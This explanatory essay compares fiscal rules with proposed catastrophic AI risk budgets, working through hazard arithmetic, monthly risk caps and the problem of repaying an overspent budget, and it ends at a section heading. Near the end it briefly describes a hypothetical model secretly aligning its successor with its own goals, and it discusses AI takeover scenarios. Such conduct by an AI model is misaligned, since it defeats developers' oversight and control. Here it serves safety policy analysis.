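# Where the comparison between fiscal rules and catastrophic AI risk budgets breaks down

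## What is a catastrophic AI risk budget, and why compare it with a fiscal rule?

A catastrophic AI risk budget is a proposed limit on the total probability of disaster that developers of advanced artificial intelligence may create over a stated period. A regulator, or the developers themselves, would set the total and divide it among companies, models or years. Some proposals cover large but limited harm, such as a cyberattack that does hundreds of millions of dollars of damage. Others cover the permanent loss of human control over AI, or human extinction.

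Governments have worked under limits with a similar structure for decades. A fiscal rule is a standing numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt or spending. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, counts 122 economies that had at least one by the end of 2024.

That record makes the comparison attractive. Anyone who designs a risk budget must decide who sets the limit, who checks it, when it can be suspended and what happens after a breach, and finance ministries have tried many answers to each question. But the lessons carry over only if borrowing and risk behave alike under a limit. That is far from obvious, because borrowing is an amount of money, while risk is a probability.

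### Deficits, debts and the limits on them

A government's deficit is the amount it borrows in one year, and its debt is the total it owes. Interest on old debt adds to the deficit whatever the current government does, so economists also track the primary balance, which is revenue minus all spending other than interest. The primary balance can be a surplus or a deficit.

The European Union has the best-known limits. Under Article 126 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (1957), member states "shall avoid excessive government deficits". A European Community protocol dating from the Maastricht Treaty sets the limits at 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) for the deficit and 60% for the debt. A country with a GDP of €1 trillion could therefore borrow up to €30 billion in a year and owe up to €600 billion in total. Overshooting the deficit limit can bring financial sanctions,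 as Statistics Estonia's *Excessive Deficit Procedure (EDP)* notes. The treaty makes an exception for a deficit above 3% that has fallen substantially and continuously and has come close to the limit.

Most countries combine several rules, with an average of 2.8 each, according to Alonso and colleagues. The usual pairing is a cap on debt and a cap on the deficit. Rules can also include an escape clause, which suspends a limit under stated conditions, such as war, a severe recession or a natural disaster. The European Commission activated an EU-wide escape clause in 2020, when the pandemic struck, and the suspension lasted through 2023. Some rules also have a correction mechanism, which sets out what a government must do after a breach. About 40% of countries with fiscal rules had one in 2024, up from 4% in 2000.

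Many countries also have a fiscal council, an independent public body that forecasts or assesses public finances but does not set the budget. Examples are Canada's Office of the Parliamentary Budget Officer and the US Congressional Budget Office. There were 54 fiscal councils at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010. Still, fewer than half of the countries with fiscal rules have one.

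Creditors watch a government's finances closely and can charge more interest, or stop lending, as those finances worsen. Economists call this pressure market discipline, and it works whether or not anyone enforces the fiscal rule.

### Why a borrower needs a limit

Governments need fiscal rules partly because the politicians who borrow benefit now, while the cost comes later and often falls on someone else. *Fiscal Rules Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of such rules as "correcting distorted incentives". The standard account of the distortion comes from a two-period model by the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, which *Under Threat* (Jonung and Debrun, 2020) summarizes. In the model, politicians want to be re-elected but cannot be sure of it. A politician who may be out of office in the second period gives that period too little weight, and so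 borrows to spend too much in the first, which leaves less to spend in the second.

A rule enters this model as a penalty. If *d* is the debt and *d\** is the level that would be best for society, a politician who exceeds *d\** loses ψ(*d* − *d\**), where ψ is the strength of enforcement. With the right ψ, even a short-sighted politician chooses *d\**. Jonung and Debrun caution that real rules are imperfect and that enforcing an imperfect rule strictly does damage of its own, so the best ψ in practice is smaller than in the simple model.

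An AI developer faces a similar temptation. A stronger model brings revenue and a lead over rivals within months, while any harm would come later and fall mostly on people with no stake in the company. A firm also can't lose more than it owns. If it could cause more harm than it could pay for, lawyers and economists call it judgment-proof, meaning that the prospect of having to pay does not deter it. Managers inside the firm also face short-term pressure. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) expect senior managers with no one independent to challenge them to put deadlines and performance targets ahead of safety.

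So the motive for a limit does resemble the fiscal one. What the limit would count is less familiar.

### Hazard and how it adds up

A developer under a risk budget would spend hazard, the chance of catastrophe in a given period if none has happened earlier. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the concept in an economic model of a leading AI company, following earlier models of environmental catastrophe. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

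Hazards add up over time. Their sum is the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability that the catastrophe happens at some point in the whole period is

1 − e^(−*H*).

The formula comes from dividing the period into many short slices, each with a small hazard *h*. The chance of surviving one slice is 1 − *h*, which is very nearly e^(−*h*) when *h* is small. The chance of surviving the whole period is the product of these chances. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so the product is e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the hazards. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 1 − e^(−*H*).

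Gan uses a monthly hazard of 0.01 as an example. After twelve months, *H* is 0.12 and the probability that a catastrophe has occurred is about 11%. After ten years, *H* is 1.2 and the probability is about 70%. The two numbers are nearly equal while *H* is small, but the probability then grows more slowly than *H* because it can't exceed 100%. Conversely, a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386.

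This is why the sums should be done in hazards, which can be added across months and across companies. Adding probabilities can give impossible results, such as a 120% chance of disaster over two years that each carry a 60% chance. With hazards, a regulator could keep a single running total, much as a treasury adds each year's deficit to the debt.

Gan also separates two sources of danger, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard accumulates for as long as a model is in use. Step hazard arises once with each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. If a company stops advancing but keeps its current model running, it adds only state hazard. If it slows down instead, it takes the same steps over more months, so the step hazard stays the same and the state hazard grows, unless the company uses the time to make its models safer.

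A risk ceiling limits the risk of catastrophe in any one month or year, as a deficit rule limits a year's borrowing. A risk budget limits the total risk that may accumulate over the whole period, which a ceiling with no end date does not limit.

### Risk tolerance as something to spend

The framework by Campos and colleagues, most of whom worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, uses the language of spending. They begin with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. They want it to combine probability and severity, such as less than a given percentage chance per year of a given amount of damage. When severity is hard to measure, the developer can describe a scenario instead of stating an amount of damage. Their example allows no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

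They write that a tolerance in this form works as a risk "budget" that developers may "spend" as they build models. A company could divide this budget among capabilities. If it wanted to focus on coding, which also helps attackers, it might assign a larger share to the risk of cyberattacks and leave less for other risks.

Nobody can measure the remaining budget directly, so the framework translates it into indicators that people can measure. Risk indicators track how dangerous a model is, such as its score on a test of hacking skill. Control indicators track how good the protections are. For a given tolerance, each level of danger requires a minimum level of protection. In an invented example, a model that reaches 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench must have a specified level of security, which keeps the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. A developer that cannot provide the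 required protection must pause development. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that current methods make such links between indicators and risk hard to establish. This is a large concession, because the budget has no practical use without them.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a research summary from the policy institute GovAI, treats the same difficulty as a reason for restraint in using limits on risk itself. It compares these limits with the capability thresholds that companies already use, which mark the abilities beyond which a model counts as too dangerous. It argues that limits on risk have the better rationale but are harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore advises companies to use them to choose capability thresholds, and then to base their decisions mainly on those thresholds. Both works say that regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable.

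### A cap of 1% a month

The most concrete proposal so far gives the risk estimate itself the force of law. It is one of four options in *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI development. One option is a temporary pause. Another reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research. A third bars companies from using their newest models to do AI research. The group regards these three as imperfect proxies for the real aim of lowering risk, which the fourth option targets directly.

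The government would appoint a set of third-party risk assessors and give each of them the access that an employee has. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a specific future period. They have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody can learn from an irreversible failure. A company's official risk would be a weighted average of its estimates, with the same weights for every company. The law could then require, for example, that each company keep its existential risk below 1% per month.

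When estimates are averaged, one high estimate can put a company over the limit. Suppose three assessors with equal weights put a company's risk for the coming month at 0.4%, 0.8% and 2.4%. The average is 1.2%, which is over the limit, although two of the three assessors would have let the company through.

The catastrophe is irreversible AI takeover, which would probably happen in steps, so its date is open to argument. The group leans towards early markers, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, because governments may have lost the power to act by the time later ones appear. It would also like additional limits for lesser disasters.

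The 1% figure comes from a worked example that starts with an AI that fully automates coding and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the example's assumptions, companies moving at full speed get from the first to the second in 18 months, with a 75% chance of takeover. The regime might lower that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies at the frontier, this averages roughly 1% per company per month.

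The sum is easy to check. Three companies for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99^54, or about 58%, and

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%.

Adding up the hazards gives nearly the same answer, since *H* = 0.54 and 1 − e^(−0.54) is also about 42%. A 75% chance over the same 54 company-months implies an average hazard of about 2.6% a month, so the example cap removes about three-fifths of the full-speed hazard.

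The result depends heavily on the 18 months, which is how long the journey takes at full speed. A regime that slows companies down will make it longer. Gan, who builds his scenario on the same proposal, allows 12 more months for delay, or 30 in all. Three companies that averaged 1% a month for 30 months would create about a 60% probability of catastrophe without any of them ever breaking its ceiling. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk has to fix that total and lower each company's monthly allowance as the period lengthens or more companies reach the frontier.

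An average also doesn't show how risk changes over time. AI Futures Project expects the early months to carry less risk than the later ones, so it would set the maximum for any single month above 1%. Risk is very uneven in Gan's scenario, where the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling without the protection that safety research provides.

The cap is very loose by the standards of other industries, as the group itself says. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in 114,155 years of flying by a single aircraft. A 1% monthly risk works out to one catastrophe in about eight years of operation by a single company. That hourly rate is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and an AI catastrophe could end human control over the future, which an air crash would not. Yet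 the group thinks even 1% a month might be extremely difficult to achieve once AI systems are speeding up their own development.

The cap's proponents like it because it lets companies choose how to meet it. A company could slow its schedule, use a less efficient but safer design, or monitor its own systems more closely, and would benefit from choosing whichever lowered its risk at the lowest cost. The proponents also acknowledge problems with the idea. It needs competent assessors who can withstand pressure from the companies. A government could use it to punish a firm it disliked, since nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. And a company that keeps next month's risk low may still neglect research whose benefits are years away. All the figures in the example are illustrative, and the proponents say they are highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how hard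 it will be to make such systems safe.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No government or developer appears to have adopted a binding limit on the probability of catastrophe. The numbers in laws and company policies measure other things.

Many of them measure the size of a harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by death, serious injury or property damage from a single incident. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October, which would let the government block a model only over an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Only the word "imminent" in that test concerns likelihood, and it has no figure attached.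 Other numbers are test scores. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models, singles out xAI and Magic as developers that rely on quantitative benchmarks.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills before Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, with the power to block dangerous models. The White House has separately given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. External auditors may therefore be in place before there is any agreed number to assess against. METR already examines companies with their consent, but AI Futures Project points out that METR's risk report gives no quantitative estimate. A cap of 1% a month could not operate without one.

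CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states have passed modest laws that mirror industry practice, while stronger ones have stalled. Companies' own policies therefore matter a good deal. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that the capability thresholds in these policies differ so much that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has crossed one. Most companies also specify little about how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary one. The median overall score was 18%. Almost every company scored below 10% on setting a risk tolerance; the exceptions were Meta at 22%, OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%.

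No company stated its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI came fairly close. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

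The percentages deserve some caution because Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They graded against the SaferAI framework, which several of them had helped to write, so a low mark partly reflects a failure to follow SaferAI's advice. Anthropic has also replaced its policy since. But the absence of any stated probability does not depend on how anyone weights the criteria. Companies also have a legal reason not to state one. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a company that published a risk budget would give the state a number to enforce.

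Set side by side, the parts of the two arrangements pair off as follows.

| Public finance | AI risk | What the pairing leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit: borrowing in one year | Monthly hazard | Does the figure exist apart from someone's estimate of it? |
| Debt: the total owed | Cumulative hazard | Can later restraint bring it down? |
| Finance ministry | Developer | Who bears the cost of an overshoot? |
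| Fiscal council | Outside assessor | Could it tell that the limit had been exceeded? |
| Creditor | No obvious counterpart | Does anyone charge more as the risk rises? |

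## Can an overspent risk budget be paid back?

A developer that overspends a risk budget can make up for a small excess by running less risk than planned in later years. But a government that has borrowed too much can also run a surplus, while a developer can't run a negative risk, so once the risk already run exceeds the whole budget, later caution can't bring the total back to the limit.

### Two running totals

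Economists usually track debt as a share of GDP, because a larger economy can carry a larger debt. If *d* is this year's debt ratio, next year's is

*d* × (1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*) − *b*,

where *r* is the interest rate on the debt, *g* is the growth rate of GDP and *b* is next year's primary balance as a share of GDP. Interest enlarges the debt, growth shrinks it relative to the economy, and a primary surplus pays part of it off. With a primary deficit *b* is negative, which adds to the debt.

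For risk, the quantity to follow is the chance of having avoided catastrophe so far. If the hazards in successive years are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on up to *h*ₙ, that chance is

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ).

The product of annual survival probabilities can stay level or fall from year to year but never rise, because each new factor is at most one. In terms of cumulative hazard, next year's total is this year's *H* plus the new hazard. Unlike with debt, no interest or growth rate multiplies the old total, so past risk neither compounds nor fades. This is partly an advantage, because an excess of risk left alone for twenty years stays the same size, whereas unpaid debt grows relative to GDP whenever the interest rate exceeds the growth rate. The disadvantage is that new hazard cannot be negative, so it cannot reduce the total as a primary surplus can reduce debt.

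### The same overshoot in both accounts

Suppose a regulator accepts a 5% probability of catastrophe over ten years, where catastrophe means the permanent loss of human control over AI. Splitting this evenly, which is a convenience, allows about 0.51% a year, since 0.9949^10 is about 0.95. *CENTRY* (2026), which presents a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, divides a total failure probability equally among three components of risk and all future steps, and calls this conservative but not necessarily efficient.

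Now let year one run at 2%. The probability of catastrophe over the whole decade is 2%, plus the 98% chance of reaching year two multiplied by the risk in the nine years that follow. For the total to stay at 5%, the risk in those nine years can be at most

(0.05 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02) ≈ 3.06%.

In general, a budget *B* with *p* already spent leaves (*B* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) for the remaining years. Here that is slightly more than 3%, because the developer reaches those years in only 98% of cases. Spread over nine years, this is about 0.345% a year, so the developer has to run about 0.17 percentage points less risk each year than it had planned.

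A government in the comparable position may add 5% of GDP to its debt over ten years, or 0.5% a year. Suppose it borrows 2% of GDP in the first year, which is 1.5 points too much. If interest and growth are equal, so that only the primary balance changes the debt ratio, the government can make up the excess by running balances about 0.17 points tighter in each of the remaining nine years. If interest exceeds growth by one percentage point, the required tightening rises to about 0.175 points a year. For an overshoot of this size, the fiscal and risk budgets behave almost identically, and a risk regulator would do well to follow a finance ministry's usual practices.

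Fiscal rules and risk budgets differ when the overshoot is large. If the risk in year one is 6%, the formula gives −1.06%, which is not a possible level of risk. Even if every developer shut down on the first day of year two and never restarted, the ten-year total would still be 6%. A government that overshot by 10% of GDP would need balances about 1.1 points tighter for nine years, which turns planned primary deficits of 0.5% into surpluses of about 0.6%. This is arithmetically possible, though voters may not accept it and the government may need twenty years instead of nine.

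A developer can therefore make up for an overrun with, at most, the unused part of its budget, which shrinks as the period goes on. A developer that keeps to its share for eight years has about 1% risk left for the last two. If the risk in year nine alone exceeds that, the budget has failed, whereas a government that overspends in year nine can keep repaying in year eleven.

This still overstates the room for recovery, because it assumes that a developer can bring its hazard down to zero. In Gan's model, even a full pause in development leaves the state hazard of the models already in use. If that hazard were 0.3% a year, nine years of it would use up about 2.7%, so the hazard in year one could be at most about 2.4% without the total exceeding 5%.

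Timing makes matters worse, because if later models are more dangerous than earlier ones, a developer is most likely to overshoot when it has least left to cut. In Gan's full-speed scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 of 18 months. The state hazard alone then reaches about 0.6 a month, so pausing at the final model for one month would carry more than a 40% chance of catastrophe. These figures are illustrative, since they rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's assumptions about how danger rises with capability, but the general point doesn't depend on their exact size.

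### Whether old risk still counts

The second difference is that excessive borrowing leaves a debt, while a year of excessive risk that ends without catastrophe leaves nothing comparable. A government that borrows too much owes its bondholders a set amount on a set date, and the next finance minister has to pay them whatever she thinks of her predecessor. No one holds a claim against an AI developer for taking a 2% chance of catastrophe, and the world at the start of year two may be exactly as it would have been if the chance had been 0.5%. This raises the question of why anyone should accept a tighter limit because of a danger that has passed.

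One view is that a developer that exceeds its risk budget should not have to make up for it by taking less risk later. On this view, past risk is like money already lost on a failed project and should not affect later decisions. Whether the developer should train another model next year depends on the danger and benefits ahead, which are the same however risky last year was. A tighter limit would give up benefits without making last year any safer. After a year with a 6% risk, strict accounting would forbid all further risk for nine years, and the decade would still exceed its risk target.

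The other answer is based on the purpose of the 5% limit. The regulator made a promise about the whole decade, and people who accepted 5% at the outset did not agree to any excess, even if it happened to turn out well. A developer that expects the regulator to overlook survived risk also has a reason to take more of it, since the danger will always have passed by the time anyone applies the limit.

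The practical gap between these views depends on what replaces the old allowance. A regulator could deduct the excess, ignore it but hold the developer to its original yearly share, or grant a fresh 5% for the remaining nine years:

| Treatment of the excess | Limit for years two to ten | Ten-year total after a 2% first year | Ten-year total after a 6% first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct it | 3.06%, or nothing after a 6% year | 5% | At least 6% |
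| Ignore it and keep the original yearly share | 4.5% | 6.4% | 10.2% |
| Grant a fresh 5% | 5% | 6.9% | 10.7% |

One act of forgiveness does limited damage. Forgiveness every year destroys the budget. Suppose that each January the regulator declares the past closed and allows 5% over the next ten years, and that each year the developer spends the full 5% by December. After ten years the probability of catastrophe is

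1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%,

although at no point did the developer exceed the allowance then in force. Good behaviour postpones the problem without solving it. A developer that never took more than its 0.51% a year would also reach 40%, but over a century.

Budgets for the very long run face the same difficulty. *What is existential security*, a summary of ideas from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, quotes his call for a "strict risk budget over our entire future". Ord treats the budget as a non-renewable resource to share out among generations. In his example, a constant 1% risk of existential catastrophe per century gives humanity another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead falls by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81%, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is about 90.5%, however many centuries pass. To stay within a finite budget over an unlimited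 future, the risk per century must therefore keep falling, so a limit that resets to the same level each century is not enough.

The AI Futures Project's cap of 1% per company per month fits the bygones view, whatever its designers would say about the dispute, because it doesn't deduct the risk a company ran the month before. If three companies keep to Gan's own monthly ceiling of about 1.6% each for 30 months, the rule guarantees only that the probability of catastrophe stays below 77.2%. The policies he simulates produce a much lower probability because they mostly run well below the ceiling, but the rule doesn't require them to.

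### How engineers keep a risk account

Engineers who plan for robots and vehicles have faced an easier version of this dispute. They often limit the probability that a plan ends in failure, which is called a chance constraint, and then have to decide what that limit means once the plan is under way.

The basic quantity is execution risk, which Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived for planners that can't fully observe their surroundings. Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, define it as the probability of failing later, given everything that has happened so far. Their motivating case is an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa, where one collision could end the mission. Execution risk covers only future failure. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) uses a similar measure, the chance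 that a bridge will fail within a chosen period, given that it is still standing. That is clearly the right number for deciding whether to close the bridge tonight.

But measuring only the risk ahead doesn't settle how much of it to allow. Ayton and Williams apply their limit to the execution risk at the start of the mission. If the first step carries a 2% risk, the same algebra as before shows that a 5% limit at the start permits an average execution risk of 3.06% afterwards. The bygones view is right that the engineer should measure only the risk ahead, but keeping to a fixed total requires setting the limit on that risk according to the risk already taken, as the other view holds.

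Self-driving vehicles give the clearest example of what can happen when each new plan ignores the risk already taken. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studies a common method in which the vehicle plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step, and then plans again. An engineer who wants to limit total risk over a long journey might give each short plan its proportional share. The paper proves that the total can then far exceed the limit. Every plan may use its whole allowance on the first step, and the next plan starts with a full allowance again. If each plan covers *N* steps, the journey can incur *N* times the intended risk. Under the ten-year budget, a regulator who approved a new three-year plan every year, at 1.5% each, could end up with a total risk of about 14% instead of 5%.

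Their remedy is to keep an actual running account of risk. The vehicle starts with a risk budget, subtracts the risk of each step it takes, and makes an emergency stop if too little remains for a further plan. The budget can also grow by a fixed amount per step. A budget that never grows limits the total risk, while one that starts at zero and grows steadily limits the average rate of risk. Unused allowance stays available, so a cautious vehicle can take somewhat more risk later. Each deduction also includes the risk of a sudden stop after the step, so that enough remains to cover the stop. In simulated driving, the method met its risk limit without the excessive caution of several alternatives, and the team also ran it on a heavy truck.

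The emergency stop limits how far the lesson applies to AI. Huang and colleagues count a stationary vehicle as safe by definition, so the truck is always allowed to stop, even when its risk budget is exhausted. An AI developer that stops training has no guarantee of safety while its models keep running. The truck also had tested statistical models of how other vehicles move.

Overspending is also different from bad luck. Suppose a plan carries an average risk of 5%, with a 90% chance that early evidence will be encouraging and leave a 2% risk ahead, and a 10% chance that it will be alarming and leave a 32% risk. If the evidence is alarming, the developer faces a 32% risk without having broken any rule. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) contrasts a limit imposed once at the start, which ignores how such futures differ, with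 a limit imposed again from every later point. A regulator would surely want some later check, because few people would let a developer continue at 32% just because the average had been acceptable. But a check that restores the same 5% each time brings back the problem of the reset.

Wang and Gros (2021) prove in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* that if a plan begins with a 95% chance of success, the chance that remains partway through still averages at least 95%, provided that missions already lost count as zero. Any single mission may do better or worse, so they compare each revised plan with the plan it replaces, from the same present position. The revision must keep at least a stated fraction of the old plan's chance of success, and the product of these fractions limits how much all the revisions together can reduce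 that chance. A planner who wants to promise 95% and still leave room for changes might start with a 97% plan, and its revisions could then reduce the chance of success by about 2.1% in all. Under such a rule, developers would be accountable for their decisions rather than for bad news, but they would need slack from the beginning.

All these methods depend on someone keeping a record. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010) show why in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*. In an ordinary planning problem, a planner who starts afresh each year, looking only at the present situation, will still follow the original plan. If the problem also includes a limit on a probability, she will generally depart from that plan unless she carries forward information about the probabilities.

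Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, take another approach to consistency. They build their limits from risk measures that compound one step at a time, assessing each step given what has already happened. This measures risk better, but a regulator who wants a 5% limit over a decade still has to decide how much of the 5% has been used.

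There is therefore a stronger case for regulators to count past risk. Only this rule can keep total risk within a fixed limit, and it removes the incentive to use up the budget early. But it gives no guidance once the budget is exhausted. After a year of 6% risk, every possible plan exceeds the old limit, so the regulator has to choose a new one based on future risk, and developers will foresee this too. A government's creditors keep their own record of its debt, whereas a record of past risk lasts only as long as the regulator is willing to maintain it.

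### Reducing other dangers instead

If a developer can't take back the risk it ran, perhaps it could compensate by lowering some other risk. The idea makes sense when the promise covers catastrophe from all causes, as Ord's does. Suppose that over a decade AI carries a 5% risk of permanent catastrophe and that engineered pandemics and nuclear war together carry an independent 3%. The chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92%. If AI's risk rises to 6.4%, cutting the other risk to about 1.5% would keep that chance the same. Funding vaccines and disease surveillance might help.

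The method has several limits. The other risks can't fall below zero either, so in this example they could offset at most 3 points however much anyone spent. As with carbon offsets, a reduction counts only if it would not have happened anyway, but here both the reduction and the baseline have to be estimated for events that have never occurred. The harms also have to match, since fewer ordinary cyberattacks do not make up for a greater chance of human extinction. Finally, making pandemics rarer does not fulfill a regulator's promise to limit AI risk in particular.

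The most convincing offsets lower many future hazards at once. Ord notes that better understanding of existential risk, or institutions to manage it, would reduce the danger in every later century. Gan's model includes a similar effect for AI, since safety research on today's systems also makes later, stronger ones safer. In his scenario, a 12-month pause at the start multiplies all later hazard by 0.356. The pause itself adds 0.018 to cumulative hazard, but the hazard from later development falls from 1.386 to 0.493, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 40%. Because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to make the pause produce the AI Futures Project's 40%, the result is an assumption, not evidence that pauses work this well.

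Safety research is the closest thing to a budget surplus for risk, but its value depends on how much danger remains, because it reduces future danger proportionally. In Gan's scenario, a month's pause at the start reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. The reduction shrinks as development proceeds, and after month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good, because the model in use is already dangerous and little development remains for the research to make safer. This comparison assumes that the developer resumes the same path at the same speed and that early research keeps its value for later models. If early knowledge fades and later research is more productive, a later pause can be better. Even then, Gan notes, a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

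### Growing out of it

Governments can also lower their debt ratio without repaying old debt. When growth exceeds interest, the economy grows faster than the debt, so the ratio falls even if the government never runs a surplus. With interest at 3% and growth at 5%, an excess of 10% of GDP shrinks to about 8.4% in nine years and halves in about 36.

An argument from economics seems to support something similar for risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) consider catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently reduce human welfare to almost nothing. In their simplest case, the hazard at any time depends only on the level of technology. The cumulative hazard is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. If that total is finite, faster progress lowers it by shortening the time spent at dangerous levels. Stopping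 forever at any level with a hazard above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually.

Suppose technology passes through a first stage with a hazard of 0.2% a year and a second with a hazard of 1% a year, and is safe afterwards. At normal speed the stages last 10 and 20 years, so the cumulative hazard is 0.22 and the probability of catastrophe is about 20%. At double speed they last 5 and 10 years, and the probability is about 10%. But the risk in the first ten years rises from about 2% to about 6%, because the faster path reaches the second stage sooner. A regulator with a 5% limit for the decade would therefore record a breach on the faster path, even though its total risk is about half that of the slower one.

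That is a serious objection to short budgets, and it also applies to a monthly cap. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the rise in near-term risk a possible illusion, because total risk can be lower even when near-term risk is higher. But even if they are right, a developer can't grow out of an overshoot the way a government can grow out of debt. Growth makes an old debt smaller relative to the economy, whereas faster progress reduces only future risk and can't turn a 6% risk that a developer has already run into a 5% one.

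The argument also has exceptions that matter for AI. If safety measures follow a fixed schedule, technology can raise risk faster than they reduce it. In one example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let hazard rise in proportion to technology while policy reduces it on a set schedule. Speeding up technology enough then makes the total risk infinite instead of finite, and catastrophe becomes certain. They argue that good policy would respond to progress, since a richer society has more to lose and can give up more consumption for safety. But governments might not respond in time, and a regulator who needs a risk budget has probably already concluded this.

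The second exception is transition risk, which comes from developing something new and corresponds to Gan's step hazard. When this risk is proportional to speed, the same advances carry the same total risk at any pace, so going faster does not directly reduce it. When it grows more than proportionally, going faster increases the total risk, although in their model policy could still reverse the effect.

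AI plausibly carries both kinds of risk. Gan's scenario divides the risk equally between them, and slowing down can backfire. If safety research achieves nothing, reserving computing power for customers and safety research raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models stay in use for longer. If the research is productive, the same delay lowers the risk. The case for speed therefore depends on how much protection developers could gain from extra time, which nobody has measured.

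### Withdrawing a model

A developer can also try to undo an overshoot by withdrawing the model that caused it. AI Futures Project wants companies to prepare responses such as naming someone with the authority to withdraw a model that behaves dangerously. How much of the budget a withdrawal recovers depends on which risk the developer had already taken.

Suppose switching to a new model carries a step hazard of 1%, and running it carries a state hazard of 0.2% a year. Ten years of use would take 3% from the risk budget. If the developer withdraws the model after four years, it has spent 1.8% and avoided spending 1.2% over the other six. It can't recover the 1%, because it took that risk at the start, when the untried model might have escaped control. Withdrawing the model is like cancelling a spending programme, which stops future deficits but doesn't repay what the programme has already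 cost.

Switching off a model may not end the danger it created. AI Futures Project gives the example of a model that tries to align its successor with its own goals instead of its developers'. If it succeeds before anyone notices, the successor will still be dangerous after the first model is switched off. The developer would then have to retrain or withdraw every later model that the first one had influenced, and the developer might not know which those were.

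Withdrawal does not work for a model with openly released weights, because anyone who has downloaded the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run a copy without the developer's permission. In the same example, if the developer closed its own service after four years but others kept running copies at the same level of danger, the full 3% would remain, and the state hazard would continue after year ten. A consistent regulator would have to count the whole expected hazard against the budget on the day of release, because nobody could reduce it afterwards by recalling the model.

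Proposals for strict international limits deliberately leave some of this hazard in place. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an agreement that would restrict training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. MIRI estimates that a run at that threshold would cost around a million dollars. People could still use models made before the agreement, including those above the threshold, and could train them further within limits. MIRI believes that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. If so, the exemption adds little risk now, but it would use up more of a risk budget with each year that governments waited to sign.

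## Is an overshoot costly, or irreversible?

Nobody can undo a year in which a developer ran too much risk, whether the risk was a 2% chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack or a 2% chance of human extinction. Whether anyone could repair the harm if the disaster happened is a separate question, and the answer varies enormously between disasters.

Whether an overshoot can be reversed is a separate question from whether the harm it causes can be, though people often confuse the two. A government can repay the money it overborrowed, but if its debt leads to a crisis in which hospitals lose funding and patients die, those deaths are permanent. Conversely, the victims of a cyberattack can rebuild their systems and sue, even though the developer can't undo having exposed them to the risk.

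### Greece's default and recovery

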